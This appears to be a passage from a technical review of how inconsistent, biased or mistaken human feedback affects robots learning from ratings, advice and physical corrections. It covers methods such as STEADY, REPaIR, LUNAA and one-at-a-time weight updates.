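When two good-or-bad ratings of the same clip differ, one of them must be wrong if the teacher's standard stayed the same. Since 23.7% of the pairs differed, at least half that share of all the ratings, or about 11.9%, must have been wrong, whether or not the errors were independent. The estimate of 13.7%, which assumes independence, is close to this minimum. But the shifts in the averages make it doubtful that each teacher's standard stayed the same. If a teacher's standard changed, both ratings may have been correct when they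 were given.

### Close calls

The conversion also assumes that every clip is equally easy to misjudge. Suppose half the clips are so obvious that nobody misjudges them. To produce the same self-agreement of 76.3%, people would have to misjudge the other half about 39% of the time. The overall error rate would then be 19% rather than 13.7%.

Some evidence suggests that people contradict themselves more often on close calls, although it comes from people judging chatbots. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of answers from a language model, then judged the same pairs again three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called the answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The Boltzmann model would predict this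 pattern, but with so few comparisons, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

The difference between the chatbot study's 68.0% and Yu's 76.3% also doesn't show that people judge robots more consistently than text. In the chatbot study, people judged again after days instead of minutes, and they could say "about the same" the second time, which didn't count as a match. Even two robot studies may differ in how many options people had, how many of their choices were close and how much of the behaviour was good.

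### Repeat ratings in other robot studies

In *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation*, Bachiller, Rodriguez-Criado and colleagues (2021) had four people each score, twice, 200 simulated scenes of a robot moving around people, on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured how well each person's two sets of scores agreed using a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Self-agreement was 0.81 to 0.88 when people rated only whether the robot disturbed anyone, and fell to 0.71 to 0.76 when they also had to consider whether it was heading efficiently towards its goal.

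Unlike Yu's raters, these raters could replay each clip as often as they liked. They also had reference points, such as "acceptable" at 40 and "good" at 60, and guidelines, such as giving zero to a robot that hit a wall. They agreed less with their own earlier scores on the second question, which suggests that people become less consistent when they have to weigh two things at once. On that question, one rater agreed slightly better with a colleague (0.74) than with their own earlier scores (0.71).

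*Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues, 2025) describes a later collection of rated robot trajectories in which each survey repeated five questions. Of the 34 people who answered all the control questions, the researchers dropped eight for very low self-agreement, using a kappa cut-off of 0.1. They dropped another six whose scores differed too much from the group's. The researchers acknowledge that five repeats are very few, and a couple of changed answers could make a careful person look erratic. The second filter also removes people who are consistent but want something unusual.

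*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) used repeated scenarios only to give more consistent participants more weight. Ten people ticked the actions they would want a robot to take in 1,800 scenarios, 20 of which appeared twice. Each person's weight was the share of their decisions to tick or not tick an action that stayed the same the second time. But people ticked 2.24 of the five possible actions on average, and someone ticking at random at that rate would match their earlier decisions about half the time, so they would still get about half the weight of a perfectly consistent person. The weighting also doesn't penalize mistakes that a person makes both times.

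### Differences between people

Yu's participants disagreed with one another even more than with their own earlier ratings. A typical person's pattern of ratings differed significantly from those of 58.1% of the others when the ratings were good-or-bad, and from 84.4% when they were numerical. Part of this difference comes from how people use a scale. Two people may rank the clips in the same order even though one gives good moves a 6 and the other gives them a 9. A robot that pools their ratings without adjustment will treat the first person's 6 as criticism, although that person meant it as praise.

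Does the extra inconsistency of numerical ratings make them less useful for learning? Yu and colleagues compared the ratings with three quantities that learning algorithms try to estimate from feedback. They computed all three from a fully trained program's estimate of the future reward that would follow each move:

- For TAMER, they divided the value of the move by the total value of all available moves.
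- For policy shaping, they used the move's rank among the available moves.
- For COACH, they used the *advantage*, which is the value of the move minus the value of the position it started from.

They had expected numerical ratings to correlate less well with these targets, but found no significant difference for any of them (p = 0.97, 0.75 and 0.81). With 45 people in each group, a small difference could have gone undetected. Still, the result suggests that when a person wavers between 7 and 8, the learner loses little of the information it needs. Giving numerical ratings also didn't take noticeably longer, with sessions averaging 29 minutes 56 seconds, compared with 29 minutes 22 seconds for ratings of good or bad.

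### Sorting the numbers with STEADY

If the problem is mostly that people use the scale differently, a program could learn what each person's ratings mean. Yu and colleagues built one called STEADY (Stabilizing Teacher Assessment Dynamics), which turns each rating into a positive or negative label with a weight before passing it to the learning algorithm.

STEADY begins by splitting the teacher's first 20 ratings into two groups. Ratings above the average go into the positive group and the rest into the negative group.

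STEADY then tries each new rating in both groups and keeps it in the one that leaves the groups further apart. It measures this separation with the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance you would have to move the numbers in one group to turn it into the other. For example, if a teacher's positive group is 7, 8, 9 and the negative group is 2, 3, 4, adding a new rating of 6 to the positive group gives a distance of 4.5, while adding it to the negative group gives 4.25, so STEADY labels the 6 as positive. For a more generous teacher, with groups of 8, 9, 10 and 5, 6, 7, it labels even a 7 as negative.

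Next, STEADY calculates a weight, which Yu and colleagues call the confidence degree. Let A be the share of the rating's own group that lies between the averages of the two groups, and let B be the share that lies between its own group's average and the new rating. Then:

weight = 1 + A + B, if the rating lies on the side away from the other group

weight = 1 − A + B, if it lies on the side towards the other group

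An emphatic 10 therefore counts for more than a lukewarm 6. In the second formula as published, however, B grows as a rating gets closer to the other group, so the most doubtful of the lukewarm ratings get the most weight. This may be a misprint.

Finally, STEADY adjusts the groups to reduce overlap. If the new rating falls within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, STEADY moves the lowest positive rating into the negative group and the highest negative rating into the positive group, unless the new rating is one of those two. The learning algorithm receives the label multiplied by the weight instead of the original number.

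The researchers trained a separate TAMER learner on each participant's ratings and ran each learner ten times on the real robot, where scores could range from −50 to 14. Learners trained with STEADY scored 4.22 points higher on average than those trained on good-or-bad ratings, and 5.12 points higher than those trained on the raw numbers with 5 subtracted. They also outscored learners trained with two simpler ways of turning numbers into labels, by 4.99 points for a fixed cut-off at 5 and by 6.07 points for a method that compared each rating with the average of the latest 20.

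The comparison with raw numbers is better controlled, because both sets of learners used ratings from the same 45 people, while the good-or-bad ratings came from a different 45. The moving average did poorly, even though it is an obvious way to follow a changing standard. One likely reason is that it compares each move with its neighbours, so during a run of good moves it will label the slightly less good ones as bad.

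STEADY has a similar weakness, because it always looks for a positive and a negative group of ratings, even if a robot becomes so good that its teacher gives only 8s, 9s and 10s. It also never discards old ratings, so it does little about change over time. If a teacher becomes stricter after a hundred clips, the ratings of those clips will continue to influence how it labels new ones. Its gains probably come mostly from adapting to each person's use of the scale. It can't correct a teacher's misunderstanding either, so if a teacher consistently gives the right move a 2, the move will get a confident negative label.

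### Why two ratings aren't enough

Yu and colleagues repeated each clip only once, to keep participants from noticing the repeats. This leaves too little data to tell what kind of inconsistency they found. Each pair of good-or-bad ratings has four possible outcomes: good twice, bad twice, or a change in either direction. The shares of these outcomes add up to 100%, so only three are independent. As Biemer points out for surveys, those three numbers are too few to estimate five unknowns: the true share of good cases, and the rates of false approval and false disapproval in each session.

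Having teachers rate the same behavior a third time would help distinguish independent slips from a standard that is moving steadily in one direction. The first and third ratings should match as often as the first and second if the contradictions are independent slips, and less often if the standard is moving.

Even then, the cause might remain unclear. Every participant saw the second set after rating a hundred clips, so tiredness, practice or a changed standard could each have lowered self-agreement. A tired person clicks more carelessly, a practised one spots the direction of a move sooner, and someone with a new standard sees the same move clearly but judges it differently. Careless clicking from the start could also lower self-agreement, although the researchers tried to screen out automated accounts.

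The participants rated recorded clips, so the robot never responded to their ratings and they weren't really teaching it. This allowed Yu and colleagues to show that people's ratings can shift even when the robot's behaviour doesn't. But a teacher working with a live robot also sees whether the feedback is having any effect, and may change it in response. The study doesn't show how consistent people would be in that situation, or how they would rate over days or weeks instead of half an hour.

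## Mistakes that recur in the same situations

When a teacher misjudges the same move in the same way every time, the situation is usually the cause. The instruction may be ambiguous at that point, the teacher may not know what the robot can do there, or two behaviours may look too alike to tell apart.

### The robot that wasn't at the fridge

Wang and colleagues asked people to teach four simple tasks in their grid world, and most people succeeded with all of them except "Start at the fridge and stay there".

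The researchers defined this task as □fridge, or "always at the fridge", which requires the robot to be at the fridge at every step, including the first. If the robot is ever on another square, the task has failed, and returning to the fridge earns no credit.

Participants had to rate those later moves anyway. They chose the robot's starting square, and some rounds began away from the fridge. Even a robot that started in the right place could step off it, because it chose moves to help it tell its candidate tasks apart. Participants had no button to signal that it was too late. Judging from the logs, they seemed unsure what to do. Some praised the robot for approaching the fridge, and the learner failed.

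Praise given on the way to the fridge fits a different task, "reach the fridge at some point". If the program treats all moves away from the fridge square as equally acceptable once the task has failed, each criticism of a step in the wrong direction also counts as evidence against the right task. The errors therefore kept favouring the same wrong candidate tasks.

Teachers who placed the robot elsewhere had arguably ignored the instruction, which began with "start at the fridge", but a person who wants a robot to be at the fridge has good reason to praise it for going there. In their own simulations, Wang and colleagues always started the robot at the fridge, because otherwise it couldn't complete the task, but the people in the study could start it elsewhere. They seem to have been teaching "get to the fridge and then stay", which the same logic can express with one extra symbol (♢□fridge).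 One of the study's more complex missions used that construction for the charger.

Most of the fault therefore lies with the specification. More careful teachers would probably have given the same feedback, but a fixed starting square or a "doesn't matter" button would have prevented much of the confusion.

People can also be unclear about what a rating refers to. In *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* (Koert, Kircher and colleagues, 2020), 20 people, most of them new to robots, taught a robot arm to finish a cocktail by adding lemon juice and sugar to a bowl. In one version, they could veto the action the arm proposed and then rate the action it took. One participant gave a thumbs-down whenever the arm's first proposal had been wrong, even if it then did the right thing. The program counted this against the right action, and the arm learned poorly. Other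 people sometimes gave a thumbs-down because the arm had gripped an object badly, although the rating was meant to cover only the choice of action.

### Working back to the correct feedback

Some teachers understand the task but not the robot, like the teacher in the first section who kept approving paths beyond the arm's joint limits. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning (2019)* found gaps in experts' knowledge too. Its simulated specialists did best at the task themselves but knew little about situations their own policy never led them into. Even a small share of bad advice could slow the learner considerably.

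Kessler Faulkner and colleagues designed REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources), an algorithm for errors like these. It estimates separately for each state and action how much to trust the teacher.

Their framework has two feedback functions. The correct feedback, F\*(s, a), is the rating of action a in state s that would lead the robot to the best policy. The given feedback, F(s, a), is the rating the teacher actually provides. A *corruption function*, Γ, turns one into the other:

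F(s, a) = Γ(F\*(s, a))

For the teacher who doesn't understand joint limits, Γ leaves most ratings unchanged but reverses some of them near the limits. The robot receives only the resulting ratings, F, so REPaIR tries to undo Γ and recover the original ratings, F\*.

To do this, REPaIR relies on a reward function that someone has written in advance and that the robot can trust. This can be very simple, such as a large reward for reaching the goal and a small penalty for every move. Such a reward gives the robot little guidance along the way, but it does show how well each attempt went. After each attempt, or *episode*, REPaIR does the following:

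1. It adds up the reward for the whole episode.
2. For every combination of state, action and rating in the episode, it checks whether this total is the best so far for an episode containing that combination. If so, it stores the new total.
3. It rescales the stored total to a score between 0 and 1, where 0 is the lowest total stored for any combination and 1 is the highest.
4. If the rating was positive, the trust is equal to this score. If the rating was negative, the trust is 1 minus the score.
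5. It keeps the rating if the trust is at or above an upper threshold, reverses it if the trust is at or below a lower threshold, and otherwise replaces it with zero.

Suppose an arm is learning to pick up a cup. It gets 100 points for a successful grasp, loses 10 for a failed one, and loses 1 for every other move. The highest stored total is 96 (four moves and a grasp) and the lowest is −24 (fourteen moves and a failed grasp). The thresholds are 0.05 and 0.35, the values Kessler Faulkner and colleagues used in simulation when combining REPaIR with policy shaping.

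| Teacher's rating | Best total with this combination | Trust | What REPaIR does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 93 | 117/120 = 0.975 | Keeps it |
| Good | −12 | 12/120 = 0.10 | Discards it |
| Good | −24 | 0/120 = 0 | Changes it to "bad" |
| Bad | 93 | 1 − 0.975 = 0.025 | Changes it to "good" |
| Bad | −24 | 1 − 0 = 1 | Keeps it |

REPaIR uses the best total because a good move may appear in many episodes that later go wrong. An action that has been part of a very successful episode can't be catastrophic, but it can still waste time. If the arm moves away from the cup and comes back, it loses only two points, so the episode may still score 93. If a teacher rightly rated that detour "bad", REPaIR would change the rating to "good". REPaIR is therefore better at catching errors about disastrous moves than at preserving fine distinctions between acceptable ones.

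### How well REPaIR worked

In simulation, a robot had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. The simulated teacher gave correct feedback only in a randomly chosen share of the states. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues added REPaIR to policy shaping and to two ways of combining TAMER with an ordinary reward. In TAMER-P, the robot chooses the action with the highest predicted human rating, with a probability that falls over time. In TAMER-W, it adds the weighted predicted rating to its own estimate of each action's value.

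Each of the three methods has a setting for how much to trust the teacher. The researchers ran each method without REPaIR at ten settings and compared these runs with the same method using REPaIR at a single setting, 0.8. In the table below, the first number is how many of the ten settings REPaIR significantly beat, and the second is how many significantly beat REPaIR.

| States with correct feedback | TAMER-P | TAMER-W | Policy shaping |
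|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 / 2 | 7 / 2 | 5 / 4 |
| 20% | 7 / 2 | 7 / 1 | 6 / 0 |
| 40% | 8 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| 60% | 0 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 5 / 3 |
| 80% | 0 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 5 / 2 |
| 100% | 3 / 5 | 1 / 6 | 6 / 3 |

REPaIR helped most when the teacher was wrong in more than half of the states. Even then, the researchers reported no gain over a robot that ignored the teacher and learned from the reward. When the teacher was 60% or 80% correct, which is closer to the accuracy other researchers have measured in people, REPaIR usually helped policy shaping but did little for TAMER-W and never significantly improved on TAMER-P. Designers who know how reliable the teacher is will do better to set the robot's trust to match. REPaIR is meant for designers who don't know, although they still have to choose its two thresholds for each task and learning method.

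The researchers also tested REPaIR with policy shaping on a physical arm that had to grasp a cup. The feedback was automated: a camera and an object detector located the cup, and the arm received positive feedback whenever its gripper got closer. Errors recurred because the gripper completely hid the cup from the camera in a quarter of the positions. The arm's total reward over 40 episodes averaged 1,788 with REPaIR. Policy shaping alone averaged 1,680 when C, the assumed chance that a rating is correct, was set to 0.8, and 1,027 when C was set to 0.2. With only five runs of each, the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

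### Why the robot needs a reward it can trust

REPaIR needs the reward function to check the teacher's ratings. For example, one teacher might want parcels in the left-hand box and rate every move correctly, while another wants them in the right-hand box but gets every rating backwards. Both would praise and criticise the same moves, so the robot could not learn which box to use from any number of ratings.

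Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, turned this idea into a proof. Let R(s) be the true reward in state s, between 0 and 1, and let C be the function that distorts it, so that the robot observes C(R(s)). Now imagine a mirror-image world where the true reward is 1 − R(s) and the distortion first flips the reward back before applying C. The robot then observes:

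C(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C(R(s))

The robot cannot tell the two worlds apart, and every point it would collect in one is a point it would miss in the other. If its behaviour would collect 90 of 100 possible points in the first world, it would collect 10 in the second. The safest compromise is to collect 50 in both, which is still 50 points short of the best possible result. In general, if any true reward and any distortion are possible, every learner's worst-case loss is at least half of the largest loss any learner could suffer.

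The robot can avoid this problem only with extra knowledge, such as a set of states where the feedback is known to be reliable, or a second source of information without the same fault. REPaIR gets that knowledge from the reward function, so it can correct feedback from a teacher who is wrong about how to reach the goal, but only if the reward function describes the right goal. If the teacher criticises a fast grasp because they want a gentle one, and the reward function depends only on whether the grasp succeeds, REPaIR may change that criticism to praise.

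REPaIR's reliance on a trustworthy reward function also limits where it is useful. A robot with such a function could eventually learn the task alone, and the teacher only speeds up the learning. When people teach a robot their personal preferences, there is usually no such function to check their feedback against.

### When the robot questions its teacher

Koert and colleagues designed a second task to elicit partly wrong advice. The arm had to sort orange and blue objects into two boxes by weight, regardless of colour. The arm could feel the weight, but the participants couldn't. They could still usefully tell the arm to go to the object and pick it up before moving to a box. But their advice on which box to choose was little better than a guess, and many would probably sort by colour.

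The program kept one table of the actions the person had recommended or praised in each state, and another of what the arm had learned from the reward for correct sorting. A number called *self-confidence* set the probability that the arm would rely on the second table. It stayed at 0 for the first seven episodes, then rose in steps of 0.2 to 1. As it rose, the arm also became more likely to question advice that conflicted with its own experience. An on-screen message said that the arm wasn't sure about the person's choice, proposed another action and asked whether that was okay, but the person could still insist.

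Although some of the advice was wrong, every participant's robot learned to sort perfectly within 20 episodes. The median was 12 episodes when people recommended actions and 11 when they vetoed and rated them, compared with 16.5 for simulated learning without human input.

Reactions to being questioned were much more mixed. Eight of the 20 participants accepted all of the arm's suggestions. Some others rejected one or two to see what would happen and then began to trust it. But six rejected more than 60%, and one of those six rejected all of them. One person wrote, "Me and the robot are a real team now", while another complained, "I feel, you want to force your opinion on me".

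The suggestions usually began around the tenth episode, and by then most people had noticed that they didn't understand how to sort the objects. Participants said they wanted to know the arm's reasons, and whether it could detect colour or weight. A message such as "this object is heavy" might have persuaded more of them. The arm also became more likely to try new actions as its self-confidence rose, which may have made its suggestions look random.

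These refusals hardly show up in the learning results, because Koert and colleagues tested in simulation what the arm had learned, with no person to overrule it. In practice, an arm that has learned the right box will still use the wrong one if its teacher insists.

The arm's self-confidence also depended little on how much it had learned. It rose equally in every state, following a timer that the researchers had tuned to this task. The arm therefore began to discount good advice about picking up objects at the same time as bad advice about boxes.

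### Looking for signs of bad advice

In *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Scherf, Turan and Koert gave the robot a separate level of trust in human advice for each state. Their algorithm, LUNAA, checks for three signs of reliable advice.

It first checks whether the person's advice in that state is consistent. If n of the last N pieces of advice (up to ten) recommended the same action, the consistency score is:

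max(0, (n/N − 0.5) / 0.5)

Eight matching recommendations out of ten give a score of 0.6, and five or fewer give 0. LUNAA also calculates a score from the best total reward seen after following the advice, much as REPaIR does. The third score is based on signs of uncertainty, such as a slow response or a lot of facial movement. LUNAA uses the lowest of the three scores as its trust in the advice, so one low score is enough to reduce it.

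The researchers first simulated a teacher who gave good advice in every square of a small grid except one. When the bad advice in that square varied, consistency and reward were enough for LUNAA to learn significantly faster than a robot with a self-confidence timer. When the teacher gave the same bad advice every time, LUNAA did no better than the robot with the timer (p = 0.605), and both learned more slowly than a robot with no teacher. The repeated error looked reliable, and the reward score didn't help until the robot had found a better route.

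Adding the signs of uncertainty solved the problem in simulation, but only because the researchers had made the simulated teacher hesitate when it was wrong. They then studied 28 people to see whether real teachers do the same.

In the first experiment, people again helped an arm sort coloured objects by a hidden weight rule, and the boxes had matching coloured labels. As intended, most of their wrong advice was about boxes. When nobody told them whether the sorting was correct, they had no reason to doubt their wrong theory, and they gave advice about boxes faster than advice about moving to and grasping the object (medians of 1.60 and 1.81 seconds). Once they received results after each episode, they became slower at choosing boxes than at giving other advice.

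In another experiment, people knew that weight mattered and could see what was inside each object, such as feathers, stones or screws. They took a median of 2.56 seconds to choose a box for an unfamiliar object and 1.17 seconds for a familiar one. Longer response times therefore indicate that people are unsure, which helps only if they are also unsure when they are wrong. Facial movement was less useful because it didn't clearly separate certain from uncertain advice, even after the researchers excluded seven bearded participants whose faces the software couldn't read well.

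Scherf and colleagues also replayed people's recorded advice from the coloured-object experiment to two learners. Using only consistency and reward, LUNAA learned significantly faster than the timer, with a median of 4.6 against 5.3 on their measure of learning time. Both learners had access to the sorting reward, which is the only one of LUNAA's three signs that could expose a confident, consistent mistake.

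### Behaviours that look alike

A teacher who understands both the task and the robot can still miss a difference that matters. For example, a robot arm might hand over a full cup twice along almost the same path, but tilt it slightly too far the second time. The Boltzmann model predicts few errors here because one handover is much better than the other, but a person watching from across the table might easily choose the wrong one.

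Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built simulated teachers whose errors depend on what the trajectories are like. In one version, the chance of a wrong answer is:

min(1, 1/d²)

where d is the distance between the two trajectories. At a distance of 3, the teacher is wrong 11% of the time, and at 1.5 it is wrong 44% of the time. At a distance of 1 or less, it is always wrong, which is unrealistic, since a person who can't see any difference will still guess correctly about half the time.

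Li and colleagues tested RIME, an algorithm that tries to detect and remove randomly flipped answers, on several kinds of simulated error. With some of them, RIME learned much less well than with random errors, and in most settings methods without any filter did better. Recurring errors are harder to spot because they agree with one another, whereas a random error conflicts with the correct answers to similar questions. The result varied by task and type of error; for a simulated walking robot, RIME handled errors linked to the force in its joints more easily than random ones.

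A robot can also avoid the problem by asking easier questions. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, developed a method called CMA-ES-IG for choosing which trajectories a person should rank. It describes each trajectory by a list of numbers, called *features*, and combines two older approaches:

- *CMA-ES* draws trajectories at random from a cloud around its current best guess, then moves the cloud towards the ones the person ranks highest. The suggestions improve, but they are often so similar that people struggle to rank them.
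- *Information gain* chooses trajectories that are far apart but that the robot currently expects the person to like equally. They are easy to tell apart, but they don't get better as the robot learns, so the person sees little progress.

CMA-ES-IG draws many trajectories from the CMA-ES cloud, groups similar ones using K-means clustering, and shows the person the centre of each group. If most of the handovers in the cloud are at chest height, three random picks may all be at that height, but the centres of three groups are more likely to include a low one and a high one.

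In simulation, 100 artificial users each ranked four trajectories 30 times. Dennler and colleagues measured how closely the robot's estimate matched each user's true preferences over the session, with 1 as a perfect match. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG averaged 0.52, compared with 0.46 for CMA-ES and 0.37 for information gain. With four features, it scored lowest, at 0.88 against 0.91 and 0.93 for the other two. But it suggested better trajectories than the other two at every number of features tested. The artificial users made more errors when trajectories were close in value, not when they looked alike, so these results don't directly test the effect of appearance.

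Fourteen people then used all three methods to teach a robot arm to hand them objects and a small tabletop robot to express emotions. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated CMA-ES-IG 5.50 for ease of use, significantly higher than CMA-ES at 4.87. Its lead over information gain, at 5.13, was not significant, as you would expect if people mainly find it easier to rank trajectories that are far apart. The participants also preferred CMA-ES-IG overall.

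Dennler and colleagues didn't have people rank the same trajectories twice, so it isn't clear how many mistakes the wider spacing prevented. Its benefit also depends on the robot's features matching what people notice. Two handovers can be far apart in those features and still look the same to the person receiving the object. If the cloud narrows as the robot learns what the person wants, the centres of the groups will move closer together, making the last comparisons the hardest to judge.

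## Physical corrections that teach more than the person meant

A person can push a robot's arm to show it a better way to move, such as carrying a cup lower. But it is hard to change only one thing with a push. The push that lowers the cup may also tilt it, and a robot that learns from the whole push may learn to tilt cups.

### From a push to new weights

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) presents a way for a robot arm to learn from pushes while it is still doing the task. The arm treats a push as evidence that its plan was wrong, whereas many arms that work near people give way when pushed and then return to their original plan.

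The arm represents each trajectory by a few features, such as its length, its height above the table and the angle of the cup. For a trajectory ξ, Φ(ξ) lists the total of each feature along it, and θ lists the weight of each feature. The trajectory's reward is θ · Φ(ξ), the sum of each total multiplied by its weight. The arm starts with the correct features but the wrong weights.

When someone pushes, the arm does three things:

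1. It bends its planned trajectory, ξ_r, into the one it thinks the person wants: ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U. Here U contains the force at the moment of the push and zeros at all other moments, and μ sets how far the path bends. The matrix A ties each point to its neighbours, so the path curves smoothly instead of jumping at a single point. The start and end stay where they were.
2. It compares the features of the two trajectories and updates the weights: θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)), where α is the step size.
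3. It plans the best trajectory under the new weights and starts following it.

The arm raises a feature's weight if the bent path has more of that feature than the planned path, and lowers the weight if the bent path has less. It repeats this process at every timestep while the person is still pushing.

The rule comes from a version of the Boltzmann model in which people favour trajectories with a high reward but also try to save effort. After some approximations, the best estimate of the weights is the θ that maximizes:

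θ · (sum of all feature differences so far) − ‖θ − θ_0‖² / (2α)

The second term keeps the weights close to their starting values, θ_0. The maximum lies at θ_0 plus α times the sum, which is the same as applying the update once per push. The effort penalty drops out because it doesn't depend on θ. Summing over the pushes is valid only if they are independent given the weights, the same assumption that other reward learners make about ratings.

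Over many similar pushes, accidental tilts in random directions partly cancel out, as independent errors in ratings do. But if every push tilts the cup the same way, the accidental change grows as fast as the intended one.

Learning from pushes is still better than ignoring them. In a first experiment, ten people corrected an arm that carried a cup at the wrong angle, too high, or over a laptop. They used significantly less force and spent less time pushing when the arm learned than when it returned to its plan. They also rated the arm's understanding of what they wanted at 5.10 out of 7 when it learned, compared with 1.70 when it didn't. But each task had only one feature to correct.

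### When lowering the cup also tilts it

Suppose the planned path has a height of 0.8 and a tilt of 0.1, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The person pushes the arm down, which changes the path's height to 0.5 and its tilt to 0.3. With a step size of 1, the weight for height falls by 0.3 and the weight for tilt rises by 0.2. The new weights favor lower paths, as the person wanted, but they also favor tilting the cup. The person then has to make another correction to undo the change to the tilt weight.

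The joints that lower the gripper also help set the angle of the cup, so one awkward movement changes both. If a small push moves the joints by d, and a matrix G lists how strongly each joint affects each feature, the features change by about Gd. If the person's slips in the individual joints have covariance Σ, the errors in the features have covariance GΣGᵀ. A joint that affects two features will therefore usually make their errors correlated, even when the slips in different joints are unrelated.

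These errors can also consistently go in one direction, like the recurring errors in ratings. Someone sitting beside the arm may tend to pull it towards their body, and an awkward grip may twist the cup the same way every time. Unlike a mistaken rating, a mistaken push soon has a visible effect, so the person can notice and correct it.

Losey and colleagues tried to prevent these unintended lessons with a second rule, *one-at-a-time* learning, which assumes that a person means to change only one feature at a time. Ideally, the arm would work out how changing each weight alone would change its best trajectory, then update the weight whose effect best matched the push. That takes too long during a push, so the arm updates only the weight of the feature that changed most.

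In the example above, the one-at-a-time rule lowers the weight for height and ignores the tilt. But if the person had lowered the cup by 0.2 and accidentally tilted it by 0.3, the arm would have learned only from the tilt. The rule also depends on how the designer scales the features, because changes in height and angle can't be compared until they share a scale.

### A simulated person who pulls too close

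Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules in simulation. A robot carried coffee across a two-dimensional world, and a simulated person wanted the coffee carried closer to the table. The robot could also learn a weight for its distance from the person, and that weight should have stayed at zero.

When the simulated person made perfect corrections, updating all the robot's weights at once gave the same result as updating one at a time. The researchers then added random errors and a bias that pulled the robot towards the person's body. Over 100 simulations, this person had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 timesteps with all-at-once updates and 3.56 with one-at-a-time updates. With all-at-once updates, the person accidentally taught the robot to come closer at the start and spent extra effort undoing this later.

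That is a reduction of about a third, but the test suits the one-at-a-time rule. Only one weight was wrong, and the researchers chose the bias themselves instead of measuring it in people.

### Twelve people and two tasks

The real experiment had a less clear result. Twelve people, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, corrected a seven-jointed arm that took a cup from them and put it on a table. In one task, the arm carried the cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Everyone did both tasks with both rules. The researchers showed them the arm's original path and the path to teach, and told them which rule the arm was using and how it worked.

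| Result | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and correct weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Final error in cup angle | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Final error in height | All-at-once better | One-at-a-time better |
| Weight updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |
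| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

As its designers intended, one-at-a-time learning reduced how often people accidentally taught the arm the opposite of what they wanted. But when only the height was wrong, the arm's final estimate of the height was significantly worse (p < 0.001).

This is surprising because a task with one wrong feature seems to fit the one-at-a-time rule's assumption best. The researchers suggest that the rule is more useful when teaching is more complicated. Another possible reason is that people sometimes tilted the cup more than they lowered it. A robot using the one-at-a-time rule would then have updated only the tilt, even though the height was what needed correcting. The all-at-once rule would still have let it learn something about height. When both features were wrong, an update to either could help.

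The effort saved in simulation also didn't appear with people, who pushed about as hard and as long with either rule. They did feel that the one-at-a-time arm needed less undoing (p < 0.01), but they knew which rule it was using, which may have influenced their answers.

### When a perfect push is still ambiguous

A physical correction can be ambiguous even when the person moves the robot exactly as intended. Ngui, McBeth and Amato point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Any of these could have been the reason for the correction.

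In one test, the robot arm had to avoid a laptop, while a cup beside it didn't matter. The training examples showed the arm moving from a bad position to a better one. All four models tested marked the area around both objects as one to avoid, instead of only the area around the laptop.

The researchers then kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop, so only the laptop could explain the correction. One model now came close to the right answer, two marked too wide an area, and the fourth, an older method, still failed. The test shows that moving objects can remove the ambiguity, but because the researchers produced all the examples themselves, it doesn't show whether ordinary people would find it natural to teach this way.

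### When people decide to step in

The update rules above don't address why a person started pushing. Many methods assume that people intervene only when the robot is about to make a mistake, and that they can tell when it is. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested these assumptions with 60 people.

Each person supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour, and could take hold of the arm at any time. The researchers varied the robot's competence and how it moved. A competent robot was set to succeed in 75% of attempts and an incompetent one in 25%. The motion was *predictable* (short and efficient), *legible* (exaggerated to reveal the target early) or *illegible* (heading towards other targets first). Each of the six combinations had ten people.

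The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. The robot actually followed fixed plans instead of learning, and everyone received the full payment. Because corrections couldn't change what the robot planned to do next, its competence stayed constant. The experiment compares people who saw different robots, so it doesn't show how one person's corrections change as a robot improves.

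With predictable and legible motion, people corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one. They stepped in when the competent robot still had about 14% to 16% of its path left, but let the incompetent one get within 5% of the end. The researchers had expected people to trust the competent robot and give it more time. People also corrected 9.8% of the attempts in which the competent robot would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the incompetent robot. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a robot that usually gets things right, so even a small deviation prompts them to intervene.

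People also corrected the competent robot when its motion had diverged less from the right target. Unnecessary corrections may explain part of this difference, because a robot that is about to succeed is already heading for the right hole. These corrections could lower the average divergence even if people treated real failures the same way.

According to the paper, people missed 11.3% of the incompetent robot's planned failures and only 2.8% of the competent robot's. These figures don't fit the rest of the data. The incompetent robot had 1,440 planned failures and 480 planned successes, so the published rates imply about 1,287 corrections, but the paper analyses 1,411. Swapping the two miss rates gives 1,409. The paper may therefore have reversed them, in which case people missed more of the *competent* robot's failures, as the researchers had predicted. This matters for designers of robots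 that treat silence as approval, because they need to know when silence is least reliable.

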